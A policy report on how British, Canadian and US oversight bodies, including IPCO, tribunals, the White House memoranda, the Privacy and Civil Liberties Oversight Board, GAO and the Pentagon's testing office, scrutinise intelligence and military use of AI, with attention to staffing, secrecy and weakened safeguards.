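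A Technology Advisory Panel helps the commissioners understand the systems they approve or inspect. Its six members in 2024 came from universities, government and industry, and some joined inspections at MI5 (the domestic security service), MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) and GCHQ (the communications intelligence agency). Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* asks whether so small a group is enough to scrutinise three agencies. It is probably enough for advising on policy and asking good questions, but not for testing many models. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, the panel's advice does not bind the commissioners.

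In 2025 the panel published a guide to judging whether the use of an AI model is proportionate. It has questions for four stages of a model's life, according to UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers*. At the concept stage, an agency should ask whether it needs AI for the purpose and how it will test and retrain the model. During development, it should ask how much data the model needs, how sensitive the data are and whether people will look at them.

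Leveson's independence has practical limits. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants that the commissioners check, also sets the budget of Leveson's office, IPCO. The budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary refused to give Leveson certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and received them in September 2024. A minister who refused to give the commissioner an AI model's test results could cause a similar delay, and the agency might keep using the model in the meantime.

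### What the commissioner reports about AI

The 2024 report has four paragraphs on the oversight of AI. The commissioner is interested in systems that help an authority apply for surveillance powers, carry out surveillance, analyse the resulting data, or decide what to keep, share or delete, including ready-made AI features in ordinary software. Leveson is mainly concerned that AI could make intrusion into privacy faster, deeper or more extensive, including for people who are not targets. Inspectors now use these criteria to decide which systems to examine.

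The chapter shows that inspectors are asking about AI, but it names no AI system and reports no inspection results. The commissioner's remit covers only AI that authorities use in connection with investigatory powers (IPCO, 2025), which would exclude a tool for screening job applicants, for example.

Leveson promised an update on AI in his report for 2025, which his office published on 29 October 2026. Press accounts of the report focus on other matters, one of which is relevant to automated analysis. GCHQ had used a "target discovery" method, which typically searches communications data for unknown people who may be of intelligence interest. The method wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism, according to Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*. On five occasions, officers stopped and detained people at ports or airports, copied their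 devices and took biometric data.

The fault came from an internet application that worked in an unusual way, which made the method unreliable without GCHQ realising it. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted as soon as it knew. Martin does not report that the method used AI, but an AI model could fail in the same way, because it would also draw conclusions from patterns that do not always mean what its designers assumed. The public has to take IPCO's conclusion on trust, because outside engineers cannot judge whether the fault was unforeseeable without knowing which application caused it.

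After consulting the commissioner's office, the prime minister decides whether to publish the annual report in full. Leveson submitted the 2024 report in July 2025, and it reached Parliament in December. In earlier years he put some sensitive details in a separate letter to the prime minister, but he wrote no such letter for 2024.

### Parliament's committee and the surveillance tribunal

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. It examines the agencies' spending, policies and administration, and some past operations. It could ask why GCHQ bought an AI system or whether MI5 has enough staff to check its output. Ministers can withhold information from the committee, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports. It generally cannot examine an operation that is under way, so it is poorly placed to catch a faulty model while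 analysts are using it.

When the Investigatory Powers Tribunal upholds a complaint about surveillance, it can quash warrants, award compensation and order an agency to destroy records. Complainants do not have to prove that an agency watched them, because the tribunal can obtain the secret evidence itself. But they need some reason to complain, and a person whom a model has ranked as suspicious will rarely know it. If a complaint fails, the tribunal normally says only that it has made no finding in the complainant's favour, which could mean either that there was no surveillance or that it was lawful.

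The tribunal does not always defer to the government on secrecy. On 19 November 2026 it confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a secret order about its encrypted storage service, although the government had argued that confirmation would damage national security. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, call this the first time a British court or tribunal has confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The tribunal will still hear crucial parts of the case in private. Unlike most people whose data an AI system analyses, Apple knew about the order and could pay for a long legal fight.

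### Separate rules for the agencies' data and algorithms

MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have their own data protection rules, in Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The rules require fairness and accuracy, among other things, and limit fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. An agency can set aside many of these duties, and the Information Commissioner's enforcement powers, where national security requires it, but its processing of personal data must still be lawful. A minister can sign a certificate stating that the exemption is required, and a person directly affected can challenge the certificate before a tribunal.

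The agencies are also outside the scope of the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which departments publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public, and no public substitute exists. Britain's general system for regulating AI is not strong either. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls British law on AI "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

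### Privacy International's study

In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), the campaign group Privacy International tried to work out from public material how the agencies use AI. It relied on leaked documents, procurement notices, official statements and policy papers. Where British evidence was missing, it made assumptions based on what other countries do and what the available tools can do.

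They concluded that the agencies probably use AI to summarise and translate material, judge the sentiment of messages, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The evidence is better for some uses than others. In 2024 the then heads of MI6 and the CIA said publicly that their agencies used AI to summarise and to find important information in large amounts of data. Other evidence is indirect, such as an extra £330 million for a government fund that invests in technology with security uses, or a reported contract for Amazon to host the agencies' data. A contract doesn't show how analysts use what the agency bought.

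This method cannot show how accurate a model is, how many people it has affected or what internal rules apply to it. It also tends to miss safeguards, because agencies rarely publicize the warrant conditions and inspections that apply to a particular tool. Privacy International nonetheless concludes that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences", which is a stronger claim about daily practice than the evidence supports.

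The study's legal findings are stronger because the statutes are public. Privacy International finds that agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, equality and human rights law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. But the Human Rights Act does bind the agencies, although it permits them to interfere with privacy where this is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Privacy International wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

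In a 2021 paper on AI ethics, GCHQ promised to use AI fairly, transparently and accountably, with people making the important decisions. Its planned uses included using financial transactions to map connections between traffickers and detecting deepfakes, according to *On Her Majesty's Secret Algorithm*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The paper described principles and plans, so it contained no more evidence of performance than Privacy International could find. Only the reviewers with security clearance can compare GCHQ's and Privacy International's accounts with what happens inside the agency, and they have not published a comparison.

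### The gap between collecting data and analysing it

Even a reviewer who sees everything has to apply laws that mostly govern how agencies obtain data, but AI changes what agencies can learn from data they already have. Suppose an agency lawfully holds records of journeys, phone calls and payments. Analysts used to search them for a particular suspect. A model can now analyse everyone in the records and estimate who is seriously ill, having an affair or talking to a journalist. The agency has collected nothing new, so it needs no new warrant for collection.

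Most of the people in such records are not suspects. Documents that The Intercept (2016) reported on showed that the British agencies acknowledged this about their bulk personal datasets, which hold information about large numbers of people.

British law regulates some analysis. An agency needs a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, and may examine bulk intercepted material only for approved operational purposes. But these purposes place little restriction on the technique. A purpose such as counter-terrorism could cover both a search for one phone number and a model that scores millions of people.

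The law also leaves open how far a machine's analysis intrudes on privacy if no person sees the data. The BBC's *UK spies will need artificial intelligence* raised this question when it covered a study that GCHQ had commissioned. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) later examined how automated analysis by British security agencies and police can intrude on privacy. (Calder chairs the commissioner's technology panel.) The view that the intrusion begins only when an analyst reads the result is hard to accept if the result leads to an airport stop, since it doesn't help the person detained that nobody read their messages first.

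AI could undermine Britain's safeguard on health records without anyone breaking the rules. A British agency must show an exceptional and compelling case to keep and examine a bulk dataset that includes health records. But if a model infers illness from trips to a clinic and payments to a pharmacy, the agency learns much the same thing from datasets that may not have needed this extra justification.

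A 2024 amendment widened the gap by creating lighter rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The government wanted the change partly to make it easier to train machine learning models. Judicial commissioners approve categories of such data, but data in a category that looks harmless can become revealing when combined with other data. NSIRA similarly found, in a November 2026 report on the Canadian military's online intelligence work, that public information can raise privacy concerns once a government organisation collects and analyses it. Bronskill (2026) reports in *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* that the military had legal authority to collect the information but its privacy protection and oversight fell short. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language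 models are eroding the equivalent safeguards in the United States, where the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counter-terrorism programmes.

In 2016 Canada's Federal Court ruled that CSIS had for years illegally kept data about people who posed no threat. CSIS had obtained the data under warrants aimed at others and used them in its data analysis centre. The 2019 law that created NSIRA also gave CSIS rules for datasets. They cover "exploitation", which the law defines as computational analysis to obtain intelligence that would not otherwise be apparent. That definition fairly describes what agencies want from AI, but legislators wrote it before modern language models existed. The government has missed the deadline for reviewing the law, according to Global News' *Liberals blow past deadline to review major national security law*.

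## US intelligence agencies after the 2026 presidential memorandum

Britain and Canada regulate their intelligence agencies' datasets by statute. In the United States, most of the rules on how intelligence agencies may use AI come from the president, who can replace them without a vote in Congress. Joe Biden issued a set of rules in October 2024, and Donald Trump revoked them on 5 June 2026. Both presidents' rules cover AI in national security systems, which M-25-21 leaves out.

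### The 2024 rules

Biden's memorandum set the policy, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the detail. The framework banned agencies from using AI to infer people's emotions, with narrow exceptions such as for the health of consenting staff. They also could not use it to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They could not circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The framework also banned tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of rights such as free speech, but an agency with any additional reason to watch a protester could probably have argued that this ban did not apply.

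Other uses were "high-impact", such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions that could affect their liberty or ability to enter the country. Before using such a system, an agency had to follow much the same practices as M-25-21 requires, but it needed an independent evaluation only where practicable.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, but had to tell the president's national security adviser within three days. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, had to publish the number of waivers every year. Agencies also had to give the national security adviser an annual list of their high-impact uses, but did not have to publish it.

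The agencies still supervised themselves under these rules. Nobody outside the executive branch could enforce the framework, and it gave the people affected no right to sue.

### What Memorandum 11 revokes and keeps

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) revokes Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework is the most obvious example of such guidance. The revocation took effect at once, but the replacement policy was not due until 3 September. The White House assigned it to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for these systems. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The agencies presumably kept their internal policies until the new guidance appeared, since under Memorandum 11 they are to update these only after that.

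The new policy could restore many of the old safeguards, because it is supposed to match M-25-21 as far as "appropriate". But this would not bring back the bans, because M-25-21 has no comparable list.

Memorandum 11 forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", to censor speech or to embed ideological bias. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance was already illegal. The 2024 ban on inferring emotions was more useful because it restricted something that may well be legal. The new wording offers hardly any protection against techniques that Congress has not regulated, such as inferring illness from travel records that an agency lawfully holds.

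The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law "at every level of command". Nguyen and Horowitz assess this approach separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, considers human responsibility the right basis for governing military AI and sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, asks whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful, which the memorandum leaves open. The privacy group EPIC is harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the language on civil liberties as "lip service".

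Both presidents relied on the chain of command, as Horowitz says. But commanders in 2025 had specific bans and minimum practices to follow, and Memorandum 11 replaces these with a general duty to obey the law until the new policy is issued.

### The terms for suppliers

Memorandum 11 is much more specific about the companies that supply AI. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

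The administration wants to avoid depending on any one supplier, so Memorandum 11 directs agencies to speed up purchases of advanced models from several companies. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blames Biden's memorandum for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Memorandum 11 also follows a dispute in which Anthropic, an AI developer, tried to limit how the Pentagon used its models. The CIA's Michael Ellis said in April that the agency would not let companies dictate how it lawfully used their technology, according to an article republished by Simple News Channel (2026).

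A good argument for these terms is that they stop a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of an operation. But they also remove a possible check on misuse, because a company that learned an agency was using its model illegally could not suspend the service without the government's approval. The loss of this check is probably modest, since secrecy prevents suppliers from seeing most of what agencies do with their models. Correcting a misaligned model could also take longer if the correction counts as a material modification.

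### Who checks compliance

The memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable" and "controllable", meaning that people can shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives, monitor it and correct it. These requirements address misalignment directly, but the agencies decide whether a system meets them. The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods to the White House.

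Nguyen explains that under Biden, a civilian standards body tested the most advanced models if their developers volunteered. Testers inside the agencies can use classified data and realistic missions, but they work for organisations under orders to adopt AI quickly. The Director of National Intelligence may also be short of staff for the work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*, reports repeated personnel cuts at the director's office under Bill Pulte, who ran it briefly before the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton in July.

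Memorandum 11 mentions no inventories, governance boards or privacy officers. It leaves reporting requirements to the new policy. The White House also ordered a classified annex.

### What outsiders can read

In a memorandum (White House, 2024), Biden told departments to publish their guidance on AI where feasible. The table compares these publication duties with those in Memorandum 11.

| Document | 2024 rules | Memorandum 11 |
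|---|---|---|
| Government-wide rules | Public framework | Public memorandum, classified annex; no duty to publish the new policy |
| Departments' own guidance | Public where feasible | No duty to publish |
| Banned and high-impact categories added by departments | Public list | No duty to publish |
| Number of waivers | Public, every year | No duty to publish |
| Inventory of high-impact uses | White House only | Left to the new policy |
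| Privacy officers' reports on AI | Yearly, public as far as secrecy allows | No duty to report on AI |
| Standard testing methods | No duty to publish | Publication "where appropriate" |

Outsiders may get to see the agencies' testing methods, which would help them judge whether the agencies test AI seriously. But they lose the waiver count, the only figure in the 2024 rules that would have shown how often agencies set safeguards aside. Those rules were in force for less than 20 months, so at most one or two counts came due. A 2007 law still requires privacy officers to report regularly to Congress, but it does not require them to cover AI.

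### What the agencies say about their AI

The CIA publicly presents AI mainly as a way to handle large amounts of information. Its chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, has said that AI speeds up data processing while people make the critical decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. Her office has built a central platform for AI models and a searchable catalogue of tools and datasets, according to Vanderbilt University (2025), where she gave a talk. A cleared reviewer could start with this catalogue, and its existence suggests that the CIA could produce an inventory for overseers with little extra work.

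CIA director John Ratcliffe told technology companies on 30 June 2026 that "we can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology" because none exists (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct". The CIA used to need up to two years to buy a major new technology and at least nine more months to assess its security. It now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and Ratcliffe said it had made nearly 400 in half a year.

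Ratcliffe also said that only people can decide which path to follow. But Insurance Journal (2026) noted in its report on the speech that current guidelines do not directly specify how much human involvement AI tools need. The speech contains no figures on testing or errors, although correcting course depends on someone noticing errors.

### Congress, inspectors general and the surveillance court

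The National Security Act requires the president to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can question agency heads in secret, and they write the annual bills that authorise the agencies' spending. They could demand the waiver count and the inventory at any time. However, most of what they learn stays secret, and a majority from the president's party may not want to press the matter.

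Congress has the most power when a law is about to expire. For example, it must periodically renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants. *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats warned in June that Pulte's appointment could make it harder to pass an extension. Memorandum 11 has no expiry date, so the administration never has to ask Congress to renew it. Nguyen and Horowitz want Congress to use its defence legislation instead. Nguyen proposes writing into law the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the testing requirements and funding for independent evaluation.

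Inspectors general are closer to the systems. The CIA and the NSA each have one, and another covers the intelligence agencies as a group. An inspector general could sample AI-assisted reports and check whether analysts had read the sources. As at the Federal Reserve, the head of the agency has some power to intervene. The CIA's director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the intelligence committees.

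Inspectors general also have to consider the risk of dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 at once, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department, whose office can also investigate the NSA and other military intelligence agencies. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate anyone. The remaining inspectors general can still investigate AI, but they know that a president can remove them and that a court may not reinstate them even if it rules in their favor.

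The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges and usually hears only the government's side. It approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Each year it also reviews the procedures for choosing targets and searching data under Section 702, so the judges could require safeguards for an AI system that picks those targets, but only if the government told them about it. The court has no investigators of its own, and it does not supervise the analysis of data that agencies collect abroad under presidential authority or buy from commercial brokers.

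### The Oversight Board's missing members

The closest American counterpart to Canada's NSIRA is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members can read classified files on counter-terrorism programmes. Like NSIRA, it can recommend changes but cannot order them. It is meant to have five members, drawn from both parties, and needs three for a quorum.

In January 2025 the White House removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, according to Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The chair, who was one of the three, had already planned to leave. The removals left a single Republican on the board. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, although staff could continue work that the members had already approved. The board therefore could not begin a review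 of AI.

The other two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended the ruling that July. The appeals court said the question was whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove board members at all (D.C. Circuit, 2025). It then postponed the case until the Supreme Court had decided a similar one about the Federal Trade Commission.

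The Supreme Court decided that case in June 2026. It voted six to three to uphold Trump's dismissal of a trade commissioner and overturn a 91-year-old precedent that had protected members of independent agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling badly weakens LeBlanc and Felten's case. Their best remaining argument is probably that the board only advises and reports, whereas the trade commission enforces laws.

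The case was still undecided in mid-November. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the board members. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that the court considered removals from two small boards a few days later. The Oversight Board was probably one of them.

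Even a court victory would not by itself restore the board's quorum. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), Felten could serve until January 2026 at the latest, while LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028. If LeBlanc returned and the last Republican stayed, the board would still be one member short, and a president who does not want it to work can leave its seats empty.

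### Speed and verification

The argument for adopting AI quickly rests partly on competition with foreign rivals. Memorandum 11 accuses them of using military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and Ratcliffe expects the country that best harnesses technology to determine the global future. An older essay in Just Security argues that hearings, inspector general reports and the threat of personal liability already make intelligence officers avoid new tools, and that failing to innovate is itself a security risk. Without such tools, an agency might miss an attack because nobody had time to read the intercepted messages.

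Supporters can add that the agencies must still follow the law. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal the Constitution or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and every agency has lawyers who check that its programmes are legal.

But the history of American surveillance gives reason to doubt that internal lawyers are enough. From 2006 the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. Government lawyers supported the interpretation, the surveillance court repeatedly approved it, and the intelligence committees knew about the programme, but nobody with access had the job of arguing against it in court. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. The Oversight Board concluded in 2014 that the law did not authorise the programme, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2015.

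An AI system could stay hidden longer than a program that collects phone records. A company that hands over the records knows about the order, but an agency can run a new model on data it already has without telling anyone.

Competition with rivals is a good reason to buy AI faster and keep its targets and methods secret, but a poor reason to stop publishing the number of waivers, which takes little work to compile and would be almost useless to an enemy. The count cannot show whether agencies follow the safeguards they have not waived. Someone from outside the agency would need to check that by comparing its records with the system's logs. The Oversight Board could do this for counter-terrorism systems if it had enough members and technical staff.

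## The Pentagon's responsible AI office and its auditors

The Oversight Board has too few members to compare the intelligence agencies' AI rules with their practice. GAO auditors have begun to make that comparison at the Defense Department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers the department's programme for "responsible AI", its name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The auditors found that the programme had too few staff and that its coordinating council had gone months without meeting. They did not test whether any AI system behaves as intended.

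### The principles and the 2022 plan

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles requiring the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last relates most directly to misalignment, because it requires engineers to design a system so that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary set out six priority areas, including governance, requirements for new systems and the AI workforce. A June 2022 plan divided these areas into 64 "lines of effort", mostly tasks such as writing guidance and building tools, and assigned them to particular offices. The plan was partly meant to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops will adopt a system sooner if they trust it.

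The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the department's responsible AI policy and guidance and offers training. The department's components, such as the Army, the Navy and the defence agencies, have to find their own staff and apply the guidance to their own systems. For example, CDAO can advise the Air Force on target-recognition software, but the Air Force does most of the work of applying the guidance to it.

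In August 2025 the department moved CDAO down a level. Its head used to report to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second most senior official, and now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. CDAO says on its website that the move is meant to accelerate the adoption of AI. The department had wanted an "empowered" office when it created CDAO in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The move probably weakened CDAO, because an office that mainly advises needs access to someone who can give orders to the Army and Navy.

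### Posts, tasks and meetings

CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). They were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher. One of the reported cases is Maven, which picks out objects in images and video to help commands find targets and unusual activity.

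The White House's budget office routinely gets no AI inventory from the Pentagon, but GAO can see more. For its audit of AI purchases, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO reviewed a classified list of over 200 Pentagon AI activities. Its auditors had access through their security clearance, but the public cannot see the list.

By February 2026, the CDAO division that runs the responsible AI programme had filled three of its 10 authorised posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). One of the 10 was for an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO that CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). Three people would struggle to keep guidance up to date for software that ranges from office chatbots to target recognition. They also could not examine 378 systems,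 though the 2022 plan does not require them to.

In April 2026, nearly four years after the plan appeared, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished. That number is a sign of slow work, but it is a poor measure of safety because a training course and a tool for monitoring weapons software could each count as one line.

The council that brings CDAO and the components together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was designing its own system for governing AI and found it hard to learn what other components were doing. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warns that the meetings could stop again.

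### Ten systems

Between June and August 2025, GAO asked ten Pentagon components, including the military services, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI use case each. The use cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The table uses figures reported by EconoTimes.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
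|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's output | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements that matched the responsible AI priorities | Four said there were none for their system |

The answers on monitoring are the most worrying. People can switch off a misbehaving system only if they notice the misbehaviour, and three components did not know whether anyone would be monitoring for it. Someone else in those components may have known, and GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The components were also reporting on their own work, so the actual situation could be worse than the table shows.

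Bot Mutiny reports that two services described practical obstacles in written responses. The Marine Corps said that the responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, where some of its most sensitive systems presumably run. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. More staff at CDAO could help with the first problem, but the second probably needs better contracts.

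### GAO's recommendations

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address its shortage of responsible AI staff. The department agreed to both by email. GAO lists both as open and has set no completion date. GAO cannot force the department to act, so it also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026.

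The department's record on those recommendations is a reason not to rely on the email. In 2023, GAO found that the department could not say who belonged to its AI workforce. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the department produced a plan in August 2024 that promised to complete part of the work by March 2027, but had sent no further information by September 2025. It did satisfy one of GAO's earlier recommendations by setting up an annual review of its AI strategy in March 2024. Writing a charter is similarly easy, so the council will probably get one well before the division gets its staff.

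### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave "responsible AI" an additional meaning in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. The memorandum requires the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). These constraints are suppliers' rules about what customers may do with a model. Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into its contracts for AI services, and it was soon in dispute with the AI developer Anthropic over the issue.

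The memorandum does not repeal the 2020 principles, and GAO still describes responsible AI as the way the department implements them. The department could reject suppliers' limits and still apply strict limits of its own. Without suppliers' limits, though, only the law and the department's own rules remain, so it matters more whether CDAO has the staff to maintain those rules. Hegseth also told CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memorandum.

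His main reason was competition. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and said commercial models improve so quickly that the department cannot rely on versions that are months or years old. He wanted suppliers to make their latest models available to the department within 30 days of public release. He also argued that models with "ideological tuning" give less truthful answers.

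Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, so he may have meant how well models follow their users' intentions or how well the department's offices agree. Either way, the memorandum treats testing partly as an obstacle, listing test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, to whom CDAO now reports, runs the board.

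There is a reasonable case for changing how the department tests AI. A process designed for aircraft that take a decade to build does not suit software that changes every month, and troops who try a tool early may find faults that a laboratory would miss. But they will mostly report faults they can see, such as a crash or an obviously wrong answer, and may not notice that a model consistently overlooks one type of vehicle. Frequent updates also mean that last month's test results may not apply to this month's model.

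### The inspector general

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) came two years before GAO's report. It was going to cover both CDAO's policies and the AI that CDAO buys and builds, but the evaluators found so much unfinished policy work that they examined only that. CDAO's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later, and officials said the lack of policy had caused confusion about CDAO's role.

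CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the inspector general's two recommendations, but it had already carried out one by the time the report appeared. The other was to issue the missing charter and detailed instructions, and CDAO said only that it was working on the instructions. GAO now cites the charter as existing policy, so CDAO has carried out at least part of the second recommendation. The inspector general's office promised only to consider evaluating AI products later. Trump dismissed Robert Storch, then the inspector general, two months later.

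The office remains one of the few oversight bodies that could inspect a targeting system and the records of its use. But the Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and must then explain the decision to Congress.

### The weapons testing office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation comes closest to checking how weapons behave. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions that resemble combat. The military services conduct the tests, and the director's staff approve the plans for major programmes, examine the results and report to the secretary and Congress. Federal law prevents a major weapon from entering full production until it has been through these tests, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them.

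In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 people before the order. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

The office had 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list in 2025, only some of which involve AI. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes had to assess kinds of weapon they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings. They have an interest in defending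 their office, but the loss of more than half its staff makes their warning plausible.

Some also worried that the services could avoid certain tests by using a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition". That would matter for AI because the route is for prototypes and products that the services want within a few years. As of June 2026, the office was analysing its workload and staffing after questions from Congress.

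The public can now see less of the office's work. The Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). POGO, a watchdog group, has posted copies of the office's annual reports and oversight lists online. Congress presumably still receives new reports, but independent engineers can no longer read them and point out what the testers missed.

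### Legal review and the autonomous weapons directive

Military lawyers review every new weapon before the department acquires or fields it. They check whether the weapon is illegal in itself, for instance because troops cannot aim it at a military target or it causes needless suffering. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends heavily on test results. Software that reliably recognises tanks in a desert may be too indiscriminate to use in a town. The requirement to review weapons is still in force, but the reviews are rarely public.

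Autonomous weapons also need approval under Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons it covers need a senior review as well as the ordinary one. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before troops receive it, with two officials taking part in both decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

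The directive excludes autonomous cyber systems because other policies cover them, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It probably also excludes software that only recommends targets to a person, since such software is not a weapon. An AI agent inside a command system could therefore influence many strikes without going through the directive's senior review.

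Outsiders also know little about how the department applies the directive. Breaking Defense reported an official statement that no system had been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for those that did. The department was still saying little about specific weapons in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has improved its own access to information, but not the public's. The department must now tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason, the technology and how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA's summary of the law.

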